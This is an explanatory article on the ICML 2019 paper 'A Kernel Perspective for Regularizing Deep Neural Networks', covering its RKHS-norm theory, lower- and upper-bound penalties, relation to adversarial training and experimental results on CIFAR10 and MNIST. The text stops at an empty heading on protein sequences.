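# "A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks" by Bietti, Mialon, Chen and Mairal (ICML 2019)

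## The problem and the kernel ideas behind the paper

Alberto Bietti, Grégoire Mialon, Dexiong Chen and Julien Mairal presented *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019. The paper is about convolutional neural networks, which are layered models that process an image patch by patch. The authors treat such a network as a member of a large space of functions, each with a size, or norm, and propose training the network so that its norm stays small. This norm can't be computed for a deep network, so they add lower or upper bounds on it to ordinary training.

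Bietti et al. (2019) address two practical failures of deep neural networks. The first is poor accuracy when labelled examples are few. The eleven-layer network in their experiments classifies 91% of test images correctly after training on all of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, but only about 51% after training on 1,000 of those photographs. The second is sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, chosen to alter the model's prediction. In a talk that shares the paper's title, Mairal (2019) illustrated this problem with digitally altered images that still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed with a smartphone.

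Both failures can come from a function that varies too much. A network with millions of weights can fit 1,000 images in countless ways, and many of the resulting functions change sharply between training images, or between an image and its near copies.

### Regularization

Training a model f on examples x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ usually means minimizing

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ Ω(f).

The loss L measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) is from the label yᵢ. In the second term, the regularizer Ω(f) is large for functions the designer wants to avoid, and the number λ sets its weight relative to the loss. More broadly, regularization is anything added to training that favours simpler or more stable functions over those that merely fit the training data. This includes dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping, although neither appears as a term in the formula.

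Mairal called the usual techniques heuristics and judged them insufficient. He wanted to control how predictions vary, so that f(x) and f(x') are close whenever x and x' are similar. A kernel determines both what "similar" means and which Ω would enforce this closeness.

### The linear case

The idea is easiest to see in a model with two inputs and no layers. Let f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If w = (3, 4), then f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The norm of this function is the length of w, √(9 + 16) = 5.

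Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the output by ⟨w, δ⟩, which is at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖ in absolute value by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore change the output by at most 0.5. The perturbation (0.06, 0.08), which points along w, reaches this maximum, since 3 · 0.06 + 4 · 0.08 = 0.5, while (0.08, −0.06) has the same length but doesn't change the output. Random noise in an image with thousands of pixels is mostly orthogonal to w, so it changes the output much less than a perturbation of the same length that an adversary chooses to point along w.

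The number 5 is also the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Suppose the sign of f(x) decides between two classes and f(x) = 0.8 for some image x. Then no perturbation shorter than 0.8/5 = 0.16 can flip the decision.

The penalty Ω(f) = ½‖w‖² keeps the norm small. Its gradient is w, so each training step shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, which is called weight decay. Practitioners also apply weight decay to deep networks by penalizing the squared weights of all layers, but there the penalty no longer measures the function. In a typical network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the penalty but not the predictions. A norm defined on the function itself would not have this defect.

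### Kernels and their function spaces

Kernel methods carry the linear case over to functions that are not linear in the input. They first map each input x to a list of features Φ(x), possibly an infinitely long one, and then use models that are linear in the features:

f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩.

The f on the right is the vector of weights that represents the function on the left. A kernel is a function K(x, x') = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x')⟩ that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their feature vectors. The functions that are linear in the features form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of K, written H. The RKHS norm ‖f‖_H is the length of the weight vector, or of the shortest one if several vectors give the same function.

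A small example is the kernel K(x, x') = ⟨x, x'⟩² for inputs with two entries. Expanding the square gives the features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². The function x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear in the input but linear in these features, with weights (1, 0, 1), so its RKHS norm is √2.

Cauchy–Schwarz applies in the feature space exactly as it did before, and gives the inequality on which the whole paper rests:

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖_H · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x')‖.

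A function with a small norm must give similar outputs for inputs whose feature vectors are close. But the inequality guarantees similar outputs for nearby inputs only if the feature map keeps their feature vectors close. With the squared kernel above, the function x₁² has norm 1, yet its value rises from 1 to 4 between the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0). These inputs are a distance of 1 apart, but Φ maps them to feature vectors a distance of 3 apart. A kernel for images therefore needs a feature map that does not increase distances. Its function space must also be rich enough to contain convolutional networks.

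### A kernel built like a convolutional network

Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, had already constructed such a kernel. It imitates the layers of a convolutional network. Each layer takes a small patch around every location in the map from the layer below, applies the feature map of a kernel on patches to each one, and then pools neighbouring results by averaging them with Gaussian weights. The kernel for two whole images is the inner product of their representations after the last layer. The map Φ depends on the architecture (patch sizes, amount of pooling, number of layers) but not on training data, so everything the model learns is in f.

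The kernel that compares two patches z and z' has the form

K(z, z') = ‖z‖ ‖z'‖ κ(u), with u = ⟨z, z'⟩ / (‖z‖ ‖z'‖),

where u is the cosine of the angle between the patches and κ is a power series with no negative coefficients, scaled so that both its value and its slope at u = 1 equal 1. One choice is κ(u) = e^(u−1). These conditions ensure that the feature map never increases distances, and the proof is short. The squared distance between the feature vectors of z and z' is ‖z‖² + ‖z'‖² − 2‖z‖‖z'‖κ(u). The slope of κ never exceeds 1 between −1 and 1, so κ(u) is at least u. Replacing κ(u) by u can only make the expression larger, and turns it into ‖z − z'‖², the squared distance between the patches themselves. For two patches of length 1 at right angles, the distance falls from 1.41 to about 1.12 under the exponential kernel.

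Cutting out patches preserves total size, with the scaling that Bietti and Mairal use, and averaging cannot increase distances either. The whole map is therefore non-expansive, ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x')‖ ≤ ‖x − x'‖, however many layers it has. Put this into the basic inequality and the result is

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖_H · ‖x − x'‖.

The RKHS norm is thus an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a small norm guarantees stability. The two are equal for the linear model, but for a deep network the norm may be much larger, so a stable function can still have a large norm.

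Distance between pixels is a crude measure of similarity, though. Shift a handwritten 5 by two pixels, or bend it slightly, and many pixels change completely while the digit remains a 5. Bietti and Mairal proved a second property that deals with this. Let τ(u) be the distance and direction by which a deformation moves the image at location u. If the deformation is not too violent (its rate of change, ‖∇τ‖, stays below one half), the representation of an image x moves by at most

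(C₁(1 + n)‖∇τ‖ + (C₂/σₙ)‖τ‖) · ‖x‖,

where n is the number of layers, σₙ is the width of the last pooling step, and both norms of τ are maxima over the image. A pure shift has ∇τ = 0, so only the second term remains, and more pooling makes it smaller. The first term measures bending. Its constant C₁ grows roughly with the cube of the patch size for two-dimensional images, which is an argument for the small 3×3 filters that practitioners had already settled on.

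They also measured the effect on handwritten digits, using a two-layer version of the kernel. In the feature space, slightly shifted and deformed copies of a digit were closest to the original, other people's versions of the same digit were further away, and other digits were further still. The kernel in that test allowed some stretching of distances because such settings tend to classify better in practice, so the guarantee holds only with a larger constant.

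### One norm for two problems

A small norm makes a network more robust because it limits how much any perturbation can change the output. So if a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by 2, the norm must be at least 20. Others had easily found adversarial examples, which Bietti and Mairal took as a sign that ordinary training leaves networks with large norms, and they suggested controlling the norm explicitly.

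A standard result in learning theory uses the margin to show why a small norm is useful when data is scarce. With labels of +1 and −1, the margin of an example is the label times the model's output, and it is positive when the prediction is correct. With high probability, every function with norm at most R has an error rate on new data no greater than the share of the n training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term that grows like R/(γ√n) and a smaller statistical remainder. When n is small, this term is large unless R is small too. Halving R at the same margins reduces the term as much as quadrupling n.

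That statement concerns a worst-case bound, and such bounds are often far too loose to predict a real network's error. Bietti and Mairal themselves warned that theirs might not fully explain how well a trained network generalizes. The bound gives a reason to try penalizing the norm on small datasets, but little idea of how much accuracy to expect from doing so.

### Where real networks fall outside the theory

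All of this applies to functions in the space H, but most practical networks are not in H. They use an activation function between their linear steps, typically the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Bietti and Mairal showed that H contains convolutional networks whose activation σ has a power series that converges fast enough relative to that of κ. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no power series there, and networks that use it are outside H.

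The space does contain networks with a smoothed ReLU, whose corner is rounded off. The activation also needs rescaling by the size of the patch, which would make no difference to ReLU. In Bietti and Mairal's plots, the smoothed and ReLU curves are indistinguishable once the weight is 0.5 or more. However, a smooth network can approximate a ReLU network very closely and still have an enormous norm. If smoothed functions approach a limit while their norms stay bounded, the limit must belong to the space. ReLU does not, so the norm has to grow without bound as the rounding gets finer.

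For ReLU networks, Bietti and Mairal proved a stability result in which the product of the layers' spectral norms replaces the RKHS norm. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. This stability result covers deformations, but it does not by itself bound the error on new data as the RKHS norm does. In the 2019 paper, Bietti and colleagues derive their methods for smooth networks and then use them on ordinary ReLU networks. They acknowledge this gap and hope that the methods carry over, so the case for using them in practice rests on the experiments.

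Convolutional kernel networks, which Mairal had developed in earlier work, stay within the theory. They approximate the kernel's feature map layer by layer with a finite number of features. Their stability depends only on the norm of the last layer, which ordinary weight decay on that layer controls, but their architecture is non-standard. The 2019 paper keeps the standard architecture, for which it can only bound the network's norm in the kernel's function space from above and below.

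### Publication history

The paper first appeared in September 2018 as "On Regularization and Robustness of Deep Neural Networks", by Bietti, Mialon and Mairal. The final version, from May 2019, has the present title and adds Chen as an author. It also adds a penalty on the gradient of the network's output, and experiments on deformed digits and protein sequences. Mairal's slides for a 2019 workshop at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris already include the new penalty and experiments. Several protein scores in the slides differ from the published ones, so the slides probably reflect an intermediate draft.

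The ICML programme lists the paper as an oral presentation in a session on kernel methods. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2019 Venue Overview* counts all 773 accepted papers, out of 3,424 submissions, as orals, so the format was not a distinction.

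## Theory: how the norm is bounded and turned into training methods

The linear model shows how to bound a norm without computing it. The norm of w = (3, 4) is the largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ over all vectors u of length at most 1. This maximum is 5, reached at u = (0.6, 0.8). Trying only u = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1) gives 3 and 4, so the norm must be at least 4.

Bietti, Mialon and Mairal (2018), in *On Regularization and Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used the same idea in the kernel's function space, and the 2019 paper builds on it. The RKHS norm is

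‖f‖_H = sup ⟨f, u⟩ over all u in H with ‖u‖_H ≤ 1,

where sup, the supremum, is the largest value or the limit that the values approach. Most of these inner products are impossible to compute, because u can have infinitely many entries. The exception is a u that is the difference between the feature vectors of two images. Then ⟨f, Φ(x') − Φ(x)⟩ = f(x') − f(x), and two runs of the network give the answer. Restricting the supremum to such differences yields a lower bound on the norm, and the choice of image pairs determines the penalty.

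### Penalties from lower bounds

Suppose the two images are x and a perturbed copy x + δ. The feature map never increases distances, so Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) is no longer than δ itself. For perturbations of length up to ε this gives

ε‖f‖_H ≥ ‖f‖_δ, where ‖f‖_δ = sup [f(x + δ) − f(x)] over all x and all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation penalty is the square of this quantity, ‖f‖²_δ. The radius ε doubles as the regularization strength.

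Searching over all possible images is infeasible, so the algorithm searches only the current mini-batch, the small random group of examples used in each training step. For each image, it starts from a random perturbation δ and takes a few gradient ascent steps (five in the 2018 experiments) to increase the change in output, shortening δ whenever it grows longer than ε. It then keeps only the image with the largest change, holds that perturbation fixed, and uses backpropagation to adjust the weights to reduce the change. A limited search can only underestimate the supremum, so the result is still a lower bound.

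The function-gradient penalty comes from dividing each feature difference by the distance ‖x − x'‖ between the images. The supremum then becomes the Lipschitz constant, which is a lower bound on the norm and equals the largest gradient length ‖∇f(x)‖ over all inputs. The penalty ‖∇f‖² is the squared length of the largest gradient in the mini-batch. Backpropagation computes the gradient directly, so the method doesn't need to search for a perturbation.

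The two penalties would measure the same thing if they were computed over all possible inputs. The networks in the theory have no constant terms, so doubling the brightness of an image doubles the output, and any steep region can be scaled up until it extends over a distance ε. On training images the penalties differ because the gradient gives the slope only at the image itself, while the perturbation search covers the surrounding ball, where the slope may be steeper.

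The kernel's stability to deformations gives a third lower bound. If the images and the deformations are limited in size, deforming an image x into x_τ moves its feature vector by at most some distance r. Therefore

r‖f‖_H ≥ ‖f‖_τ, where ‖f‖_τ = sup |f(x_τ) − f(x)|.

For handwritten digits, Bietti and colleagues generate 32 random deformations of each digit in the mini-batch and penalize the square of the largest change in output. This resembles data augmentation, which adds deformed copies to the training set, except that the penalty depends only on the copy that changes the output most.

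A small deformation of size α changes the image from x to approximately x + αt, where the tangent vector t gives the rate at which each pixel starts to change. The output then changes by about α⟨∇f(x), t⟩. Tangent propagation, which Simard, LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, penalizes the square of ⟨∇f(x), t⟩. This flattens the function only along the chosen deformations, so the network's output can still change sharply in response to other changes, such as the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8.

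A classifier for ten classes has ten outputs, and Bietti et al. add up the penalties for all of them. The perturbation penalty then requires a separate search for each class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Using one perturbation for all outputs takes less computation but gives a weaker lower bound.

### The relation to adversarial training

The perturbation search comes from PGD training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated as minimizing

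(1/n) Σ max L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For each training image, projected gradient steps search for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss, and the network then trains on the perturbed image with its original label. Mądry and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, while the kernel theory limits the total length of δ. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This makes a single search reasonably trustworthy with either limit, though it can't rule out a rare worst case that gradient steps don't reach.

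A short calculation connects PGD training to the norm. Suppose the loss is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than the output does. This is true of the logistic loss and of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. A perturbation of length ε changes the output by at most ε‖f‖_H, so

max L(y, f(x + δ)) ≤ L(y, f(x)) + ε‖f‖_H.

Averaging over the training set shows that the PGD objective is at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖f‖_H. Minimizing this upper bound therefore limits the PGD objective. But a network can have a small PGD objective and a very large norm, so minimizing the PGD objective doesn't necessarily limit the norm.

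In one classical case the two sides are equal. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) studied linear classifiers with the hinge loss, on data that no linear classifier separates perfectly. They let an adversary perturb the training examples, with the sizes of the perturbations summing to at most c, and proved that the worst-case total loss is exactly the ordinary total loss plus c‖w‖. Every linear classifier misclassifies at least one example, and the hinge loss on that example increases linearly as the adversary moves it further to the wrong side. The adversary can therefore raise the total loss by c‖w‖ by perturbing only that example.

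PGD training lets the adversary use the full budget ε on every example, so the equality no longer holds. With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the adversary can lower any margin by 0.5. An example with margin 0.2 has a hinge loss of 0.8, which rises to 1.3. An example with margin 2 has zero loss before and after the attack. A norm penalty would add 0.5 for both. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, similarly observe that adding the full amount for every example is too conservative when a good robust linear classifier exists. Bietti and colleagues describe the PGD behaviour as adaptive regularization, which may automatically weaken on easy datasets.

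The older loss-gradient penalty, which approximates PGD training when ε is small, is adaptive for the same reason. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of f multiplied by the slope of the loss. For an example with a margin of 3 under the logistic loss, that slope has a magnitude of about 0.047. The penalty squares the gradient, so the example gets about 0.2% of the weight it would have if the penalty used the gradient of f alone.

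Bietti et al. stress two differences between their perturbation penalty and PGD training. First, the penalty is separate from the loss and depends only on how the output changes, so it needs no labels and could in principle use unlabelled images. Second, they aim for global stability, meaning they want to control the largest change anywhere, whereas PGD training averages a local worst case over the training examples and may leave the function steep elsewhere. This second difference is smaller in practice, because the penalty is also computed only near training images. However, the penalty uses the worst image in each mini-batch instead of an average, and it continues to act on images that the network already classifies with a large margin.

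### Upper bounds from the layers

A lower bound can be small while the norm is huge. Guaranteed control requires an upper bound, and Bietti and Mairal had derived one from the weights. For a network with layers W₁, …, Wₙ and final weights w, they proved

‖f‖²_H ≤ ‖w‖² C²(‖Wₙ‖² C²(‖Wₙ₋₁‖² … C²(‖W₁‖²_F) … )).

Here ‖W₁‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and the bound uses spectral norms for the other layers. C² is an increasing function that depends on the activation and the kernel. The bound's numerical value is rarely useful in practice, but the formula shows that shrinking any layer's norm lowers the bound.

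Bietti and colleagues turn this into two training methods. The simpler one adds λ Σ‖W_l‖² to the loss, where ‖W_l‖ is the spectral norm of layer l. For a given sum of squares, the product of the norms is largest when they are all equal, so a small sum also forces a small product. Unlike weight decay, which shrinks all the weights of a layer, this penalty acts only on the direction the layer stretches most. The power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weight matrix and its transpose, finds that direction approximately in one or two rounds. A full singular value decomposition finds it exactly but is slower.

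The spectral norm constraint instead sets a cap τ. After each gradient step, the algorithm decomposes every weight matrix into its singular values, which are its stretching factors along different directions, and cuts any value above τ down to τ. Imposing the final cap from the start hardly let the loss decrease at all. The authors therefore tighten it gradually, with a cap at time t of

τ(1 + e^(−t/κ)),

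where κ is now a time constant, not the kernel function. The cap starts at 2τ and approaches τ. They set the time constant to 2 epochs (passes through the training data) for small datasets and to 50 for robustness. With the shorter setting, the cap is within 1% of τ after ten epochs.

For convolutional layers, Bietti et al. apply the cap to the filter weights rearranged as a matrix. This takes less computation than analysing the whole convolution, but the layer can still amplify an image by more than the cap. For example, a single 3×3 filter whose nine entries all equal 1/3 has norm 1 as a matrix, yet away from the edges it makes a uniformly grey image three times as bright.

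### How loose the upper bound can be

In their measurements, Bietti et al. use the product of the layers' spectral norms as a stand-in for the upper bound. The product matches the formula above only in simple linear cases, and even then the Frobenius norm must replace the spectral norm in the first layer. If the kernel function and the activation are both e^(u−1), then C²(s) = e^(s−1). If every layer has norm 1, the bound is 1. If two layers have norm 2 and the final weights have norm 1, the bound on ‖f‖_H is about 10¹⁷, while the product of the norms is 4. The true norm may be far below 10¹⁷.

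If the spectral norms are those of the full layers, their product bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, even for ReLU networks. But this bound can be loose too. Suppose the first layer is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first input and halves the second, and the second layer is (0, 1), which drops the first value and passes on the second. The spectral norms are 2 and 1, so their product is 2, but the network computes 0.5x₂ (or the ReLU of it), which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. The bound is tight only when the second layer responds most to the direction that the first layer stretches most, and here the second layer drops that direction.

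The same network illustrates why Bietti et al. combine both kinds of bound. A perturbation or gradient penalty acts on the function itself, so it would measure the correct slope of 0.5 whatever weights produce it. Such penalties are also easy to apply to other architectures. But they sample the function only near training data, so a network could satisfy them by being flat around each training image and steep in between, close to the boundary between classes. A spectral norm constraint limits steepness everywhere, but the limit may be too loose to affect the function much, or too tight for the network to fit the data. When the two are combined, the constraint rules out extreme functions and the penalty favours the more stable of the rest. This argument is plausible but not proven, and experiments are needed to show how far apart the two bounds are in trained networks and whether the combination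 improves accuracy.

### A guarantee on robust error

PGD-trained networks often fail to carry their robustness over to new images. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a network with about 96% accuracy on perturbed training images from CIFAR10 but only 47% on perturbed test images. Proposition 1 of the 2019 paper bounds the robust error on new data, which is the probability that some perturbation of length at most ε makes the prediction wrong. With probability at least 1 − p over the choice of n training examples, every f in H and every γ > 0 satisfy

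robust error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖_H) + Õ(‖f‖_H B/(γ√n) + √(log(1/p)/n)).

B is the root-mean-square length of the training images' feature vectors, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary margin bound, so an adversary changes only the required margin. With norm 5 and ε = 0.1, this margin rises by 2 · 0.1 · 5 = 1.

The proof has three steps:

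1. A perturbation of length ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖f‖_H. The robust error is therefore no larger than the probability that a new example has a margin below that amount.
2. For functions with norm at most a fixed λ, a standard argument replaces this probability with the share of training examples whose margin is below γ + λε, plus an error term. The error term comes from the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can match random +1 and −1 labels. A smaller λ makes it smaller.
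3. The norm of the trained network isn't known in advance, so the authors apply the second step to every power of two, λ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on (and to the fractions below 1), and divide the failure probability p among them. A function with norm 5 falls under λ = 8.

The factor 2 comes from this last step, because the next power of two is never more than twice the norm. For norm 5, the proof requires an increase of only 8 · 0.1 = 0.8, while the bound in the proposition is 2 · 5 · 0.1 = 1. A finer grid than powers of two would bring the factor closer to 1.

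Reducing the norm helps in both places where it appears, but only if the margins don't shrink in proportion. Halving every output, for example, halves both the norm and the margins, so it doesn't help. The relevant quantity is the margin divided by the norm, and the 2018 version of the paper proposed comparing training methods by the distribution of this ratio.

The proposition doesn't certify any particular network, because that would require knowing ‖f‖_H or an upper bound on it. A lower bound isn't enough, because it makes the required margin look smaller than it is. The available upper bound can be too large to be useful. If B = 1, γ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the main error term, before the hidden constants, is about 0.32 for a norm of 5 and 3.2 for a norm of 50. The second value is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. Ordinary ReLU networks also lie outside H. Even with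 a known norm, the result would apply to the average error rate and not to the safety of a given image. Later work on certified Lipschitz networks addresses the latter.

Two other groups published bounds on robust error about the same time, in October 2018. Khim and Loh replace the network with a modified one whose ordinary error is at least as large as the original's robust error. Their "tree transform" splits the network into all its paths from input to output and lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for each path. This adversary is stronger than any real one, but the bound applies to networks of any depth and depends on norms of the weight matrices, which are easy to compute. Like the spectral norm product, it multiplies these norms across layers, so it can be very loose.

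Yin and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the Rademacher complexity when an adversary may change every pixel by up to ε. For networks with a bounded product of spectral norms, this complexity is at least proportional to ε√(d/n), where d is the number of input values. Proposition 1 has no factor of √d because it measures perturbations by their Euclidean length. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation of length ε√3072, or about 55ε. Proposition 1 would therefore require about 55 times the extra margin it requires for a perturbation of length ε. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights avoids the √d factor for linear classifiers, and Yin and colleagues obtained a similar bound for networks with one hidden layer. Their lower bounds apply to whole classes of functions, so an individual trained network may do better.

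### Generative adversarial networks

Bietti and colleagues also use the norm to reinterpret generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Practitioners already stabilized the discriminator with gradient penalties or spectral normalization, which they interpret as approximate limits on its RKHS norm. Under this interpretation, the discriminator estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference in average output between real and generated images that any function of norm at most 1 can achieve. With n samples, the estimation error decreases as n^(−1/2). The usual interpretation allows all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, and its error decreases only as n^(−1/d), which is extremely slow for images because their dimension d is large. Bietti and colleagues offer this as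 an explanation of existing practice and don't test it.

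## The authors' experiments on small datasets and adversarial robustness

Bietti and colleagues tested their methods on small sets of photographs, handwritten digits and protein sequences. They also trained networks on all of CIFAR10 to test how well the networks withstand adversarial attacks. They used common architectures and looked only at what regularization adds.

### Photographs

Bietti et al. trained two networks on 1,000 or 5,000 CIFAR10 images. VGG-11 is a plain stack of eleven layers, and ResNet-18 has eighteen layers with shortcuts that skip some of them. They trained for 500 epochs in each run and chose each method's settings using a separate validation set. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with data augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips) before the slash and without it after. "Constraint" means the spectral norm constraint.

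| Method | VGG-11, 1,000 images | VGG-11, 5,000 images | ResNet-18, 1,000 images | ResNet-18, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 51.32 / 43.95 | 72.80 / 58.56 | 44.85 / 37.09 | 73.06 / 53.33 |
| Constraint | 54.14 / 46.70 | 75.14 / 63.81 | 47.12 / 37.28 | 76.23 / 55.60 |
| PGD training | 51.25 / 44.40 | 73.18 / 58.98 | 45.80 / 41.87 | 72.53 / 55.92 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 55.19 / 43.88 | 75.38 / 59.20 | 49.30 / 44.65 | 75.22 / 55.36 |
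| Perturbation penalty | 51.41 / 45.07 | 72.98 / 61.45 | 48.73 / 43.72 | 72.78 / 56.50 |
| Function-gradient penalty | 54.80 / 46.37 | 73.90 / 60.17 | 48.99 / 44.97 | 73.83 / 57.92 |
| PGD training + constraint | 54.19 / 46.66 | 74.61 / 64.50 | 47.47 / 41.25 | 77.19 / 57.43 |
| Loss-gradient penalty + constraint | 55.32 / 46.88 | 75.11 / 63.54 | 48.73 / 42.78 | 77.73 / 57.09 |
| Perturbation penalty + constraint | 54.02 / 46.72 | 74.55 / 64.33 | 48.12 / 43.56 | 75.64 / 59.03 |
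| Function-gradient penalty + constraint | 55.24 / 46.80 | 72.31 / 63.74 | 49.06 / 44.92 | 72.24 / 57.56 |

For VGG-11 with 1,000 images and augmentation, the best accuracy is 55.32%, four points above weight decay. The loss-gradient penalty alone reaches 55.19%, while PGD training does not improve on weight decay. The authors suggest that gradient penalties often do better than perturbation searches because backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, which may make training easier.

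Without augmentation, the loss-gradient penalty doesn't help VGG-11 either, while the function-gradient penalty adds 2.4 points. One possible reason is that penalties on the loss weaken once a network has memorized 1,000 unchanging images with large margins. But the loss-gradient penalty adds 7.6 points to ResNet-18 without augmentation, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Crops and flips improve VGG-11's accuracy more than any of the regularizers do. With 1,000 training images, adding them to weight decay raises accuracy by 7.4 points, whereas the best method without them improves on weight decay alone by 2.9 points.

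Each score in the table comes from a single random subset of the training images. To check the differences, Bietti and colleagues drew ten new subsets and compared pairs of methods with paired t-tests, keeping all settings fixed except the learning rate. The function-gradient penalty beat weight decay in all eight combinations of network, dataset size and augmentation. It also beat the loss-gradient penalty in all four cases without augmentation. With augmentation, the loss-gradient penalty was significantly better in three of the four cases, all but ResNet-18 with 1,000 images. In that case, the function-gradient penalty did better over the ten subsets despite scoring slightly lower in the table (48.99 against 49.30), so gaps of a few tenths of a point in the table are weak evidence that one method is better.

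The authors left batch normalization out of the networks because it would interact with the limits on spectral norms. Batch normalization rescales each layer's outputs using statistics of the mini-batch. Standard ResNets use it, and it has a regularizing effect of its own, so these experiments don't show how much the penalties would add to a standard ResNet.

### Does combining the two bounds help?

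The paper recommends combining a lower-bound penalty with the spectral norm constraint, because the combination "often" gives better results than either part alone. The table moderately supports this claim. A combination has the highest score in five of the eight settings, but only 15 of the 32 scores for combinations are higher than the scores of both parts, four of them by 0.1 points or less.

The t-tests are less favourable. They compare the two gradient penalties with and without the constraint, and adding it significantly improved results in 6 of 16 comparisons. Only one of those six used data augmentation, for ResNet-18 with 5,000 images. The authors ran 56 tests on CIFAR10 and treated p-values below 0.05 as significant, so a few results could be significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would leave four of the six.

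In some settings, the combination did worse than the penalty alone. With 5,000 images and augmentation, adding the constraint to the function-gradient penalty lowered VGG-11's accuracy from 73.90% to 72.31% and ResNet-18's from 73.83% to 72.24%. Both combinations scored below plain weight decay, even though the constraint alone scored well above it. With 1,000 images, adding the constraint to the loss-gradient penalty also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy, with and without augmentation.

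The search for settings may be partly responsible. For the function-gradient penalty alone, the authors tried seven weights, starting at 0.00003. In the combination they tried only 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each with three caps. If 5,000 augmented images need a very light penalty, the combined search could not have found it. Similarly, they tried weights up to 3 for the loss-gradient penalty alone, but only up to 0.1 in combination. On the other hand, they tried 9 or 12 settings for each combination and only 4 to 8 for most single methods, so the search had more chances to find a good setting for the combinations.

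### The labels used for tuning

The main experiments used 10,000 labelled validation images to choose the settings, ten times as many as in the smaller training set. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge this and justify it as a way to study each method's potential. In practice, someone with 11,000 labelled images would train on most of them. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 training images raises the accuracy of VGG-11 with weight decay and augmentation from 51.32% to 72.80%, more than five times the gain from the best regularizer.

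The authors therefore repeated the experiments on photographs and digits with 1,000 validation examples. This is more realistic, but it still at least doubles the number of labels needed. The results apply best when a related task or earlier experience suggests reasonable settings.

### Handwritten digits

The digit experiments test the penalty on deformations. They use 300 or 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They also use Infinite MNIST, a program that generates unlimited slightly deformed copies. The network has five layers and averages neighbouring values after each convolution, which brings it closer to the architecture in the kernel theory. In these experiments, augmentation means training on deformed copies with their original labels.

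| Method | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 89.32 | 94.08 |
| Weight decay, with augmentation | 92.41 | 95.64 |
| Perturbation penalty | 94.17 | 96.99 |
| Tangent propagation | 94.18 | 96.98 |
| Deformation penalty | 94.42 | 97.13 |
| Loss-gradient penalty, with augmentation | 95.05 | 97.48 |
| Deformation + perturbation penalties | 95.23 | 97.66 |
| Deformation + perturbation penalties, with augmentation | 95.53 | 97.56 |
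| Deformation + perturbation penalties + constraint, with augmentation | 95.40 | 97.77 |

With 300 digits, combining the deformation and perturbation penalties gave an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 7.6% for ordinary augmentation. Even the perturbation penalty alone, which never uses a deformed digit, did better than augmentation with weight decay. In the tests on ten subsets, the two penalties together did better than either one alone, with p-values of 2 in a million or less. The combination also kept its advantage with the smaller validation set, where its accuracy was 95.15%, compared with 91.91% for weight decay with augmentation.

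However, an older method, the loss-gradient penalty with augmentation, came close at 95.05%, and with 300 digits t-tests showed no significant difference between it and the full combination in the last row of the table. It was less reliable, performing poorly on some subsets because training became unstable. Bietti and colleagues suspect that the penalty weight, chosen on the original subset, was too large.

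The authors interpret the success of the two penalties together as a sign that using two kinds of perturbation gives a tighter lower bound on the RKHS norm. The accuracies are consistent with this but don't establish it. A handwritten digit remains the same digit after a small deformation or a small pixel change, so penalties for each could help even if the norm were irrelevant.

The spectral norm constraint adds little here. Without augmentation, it lowers the pair's accuracy from 95.23% to 95.20% with 300 digits and from 97.66% to 97.60% with 1,000. The tests favour the version with both the constraint and augmentation over the plain pair, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the constraint from that of augmentation.

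### Protein sequences

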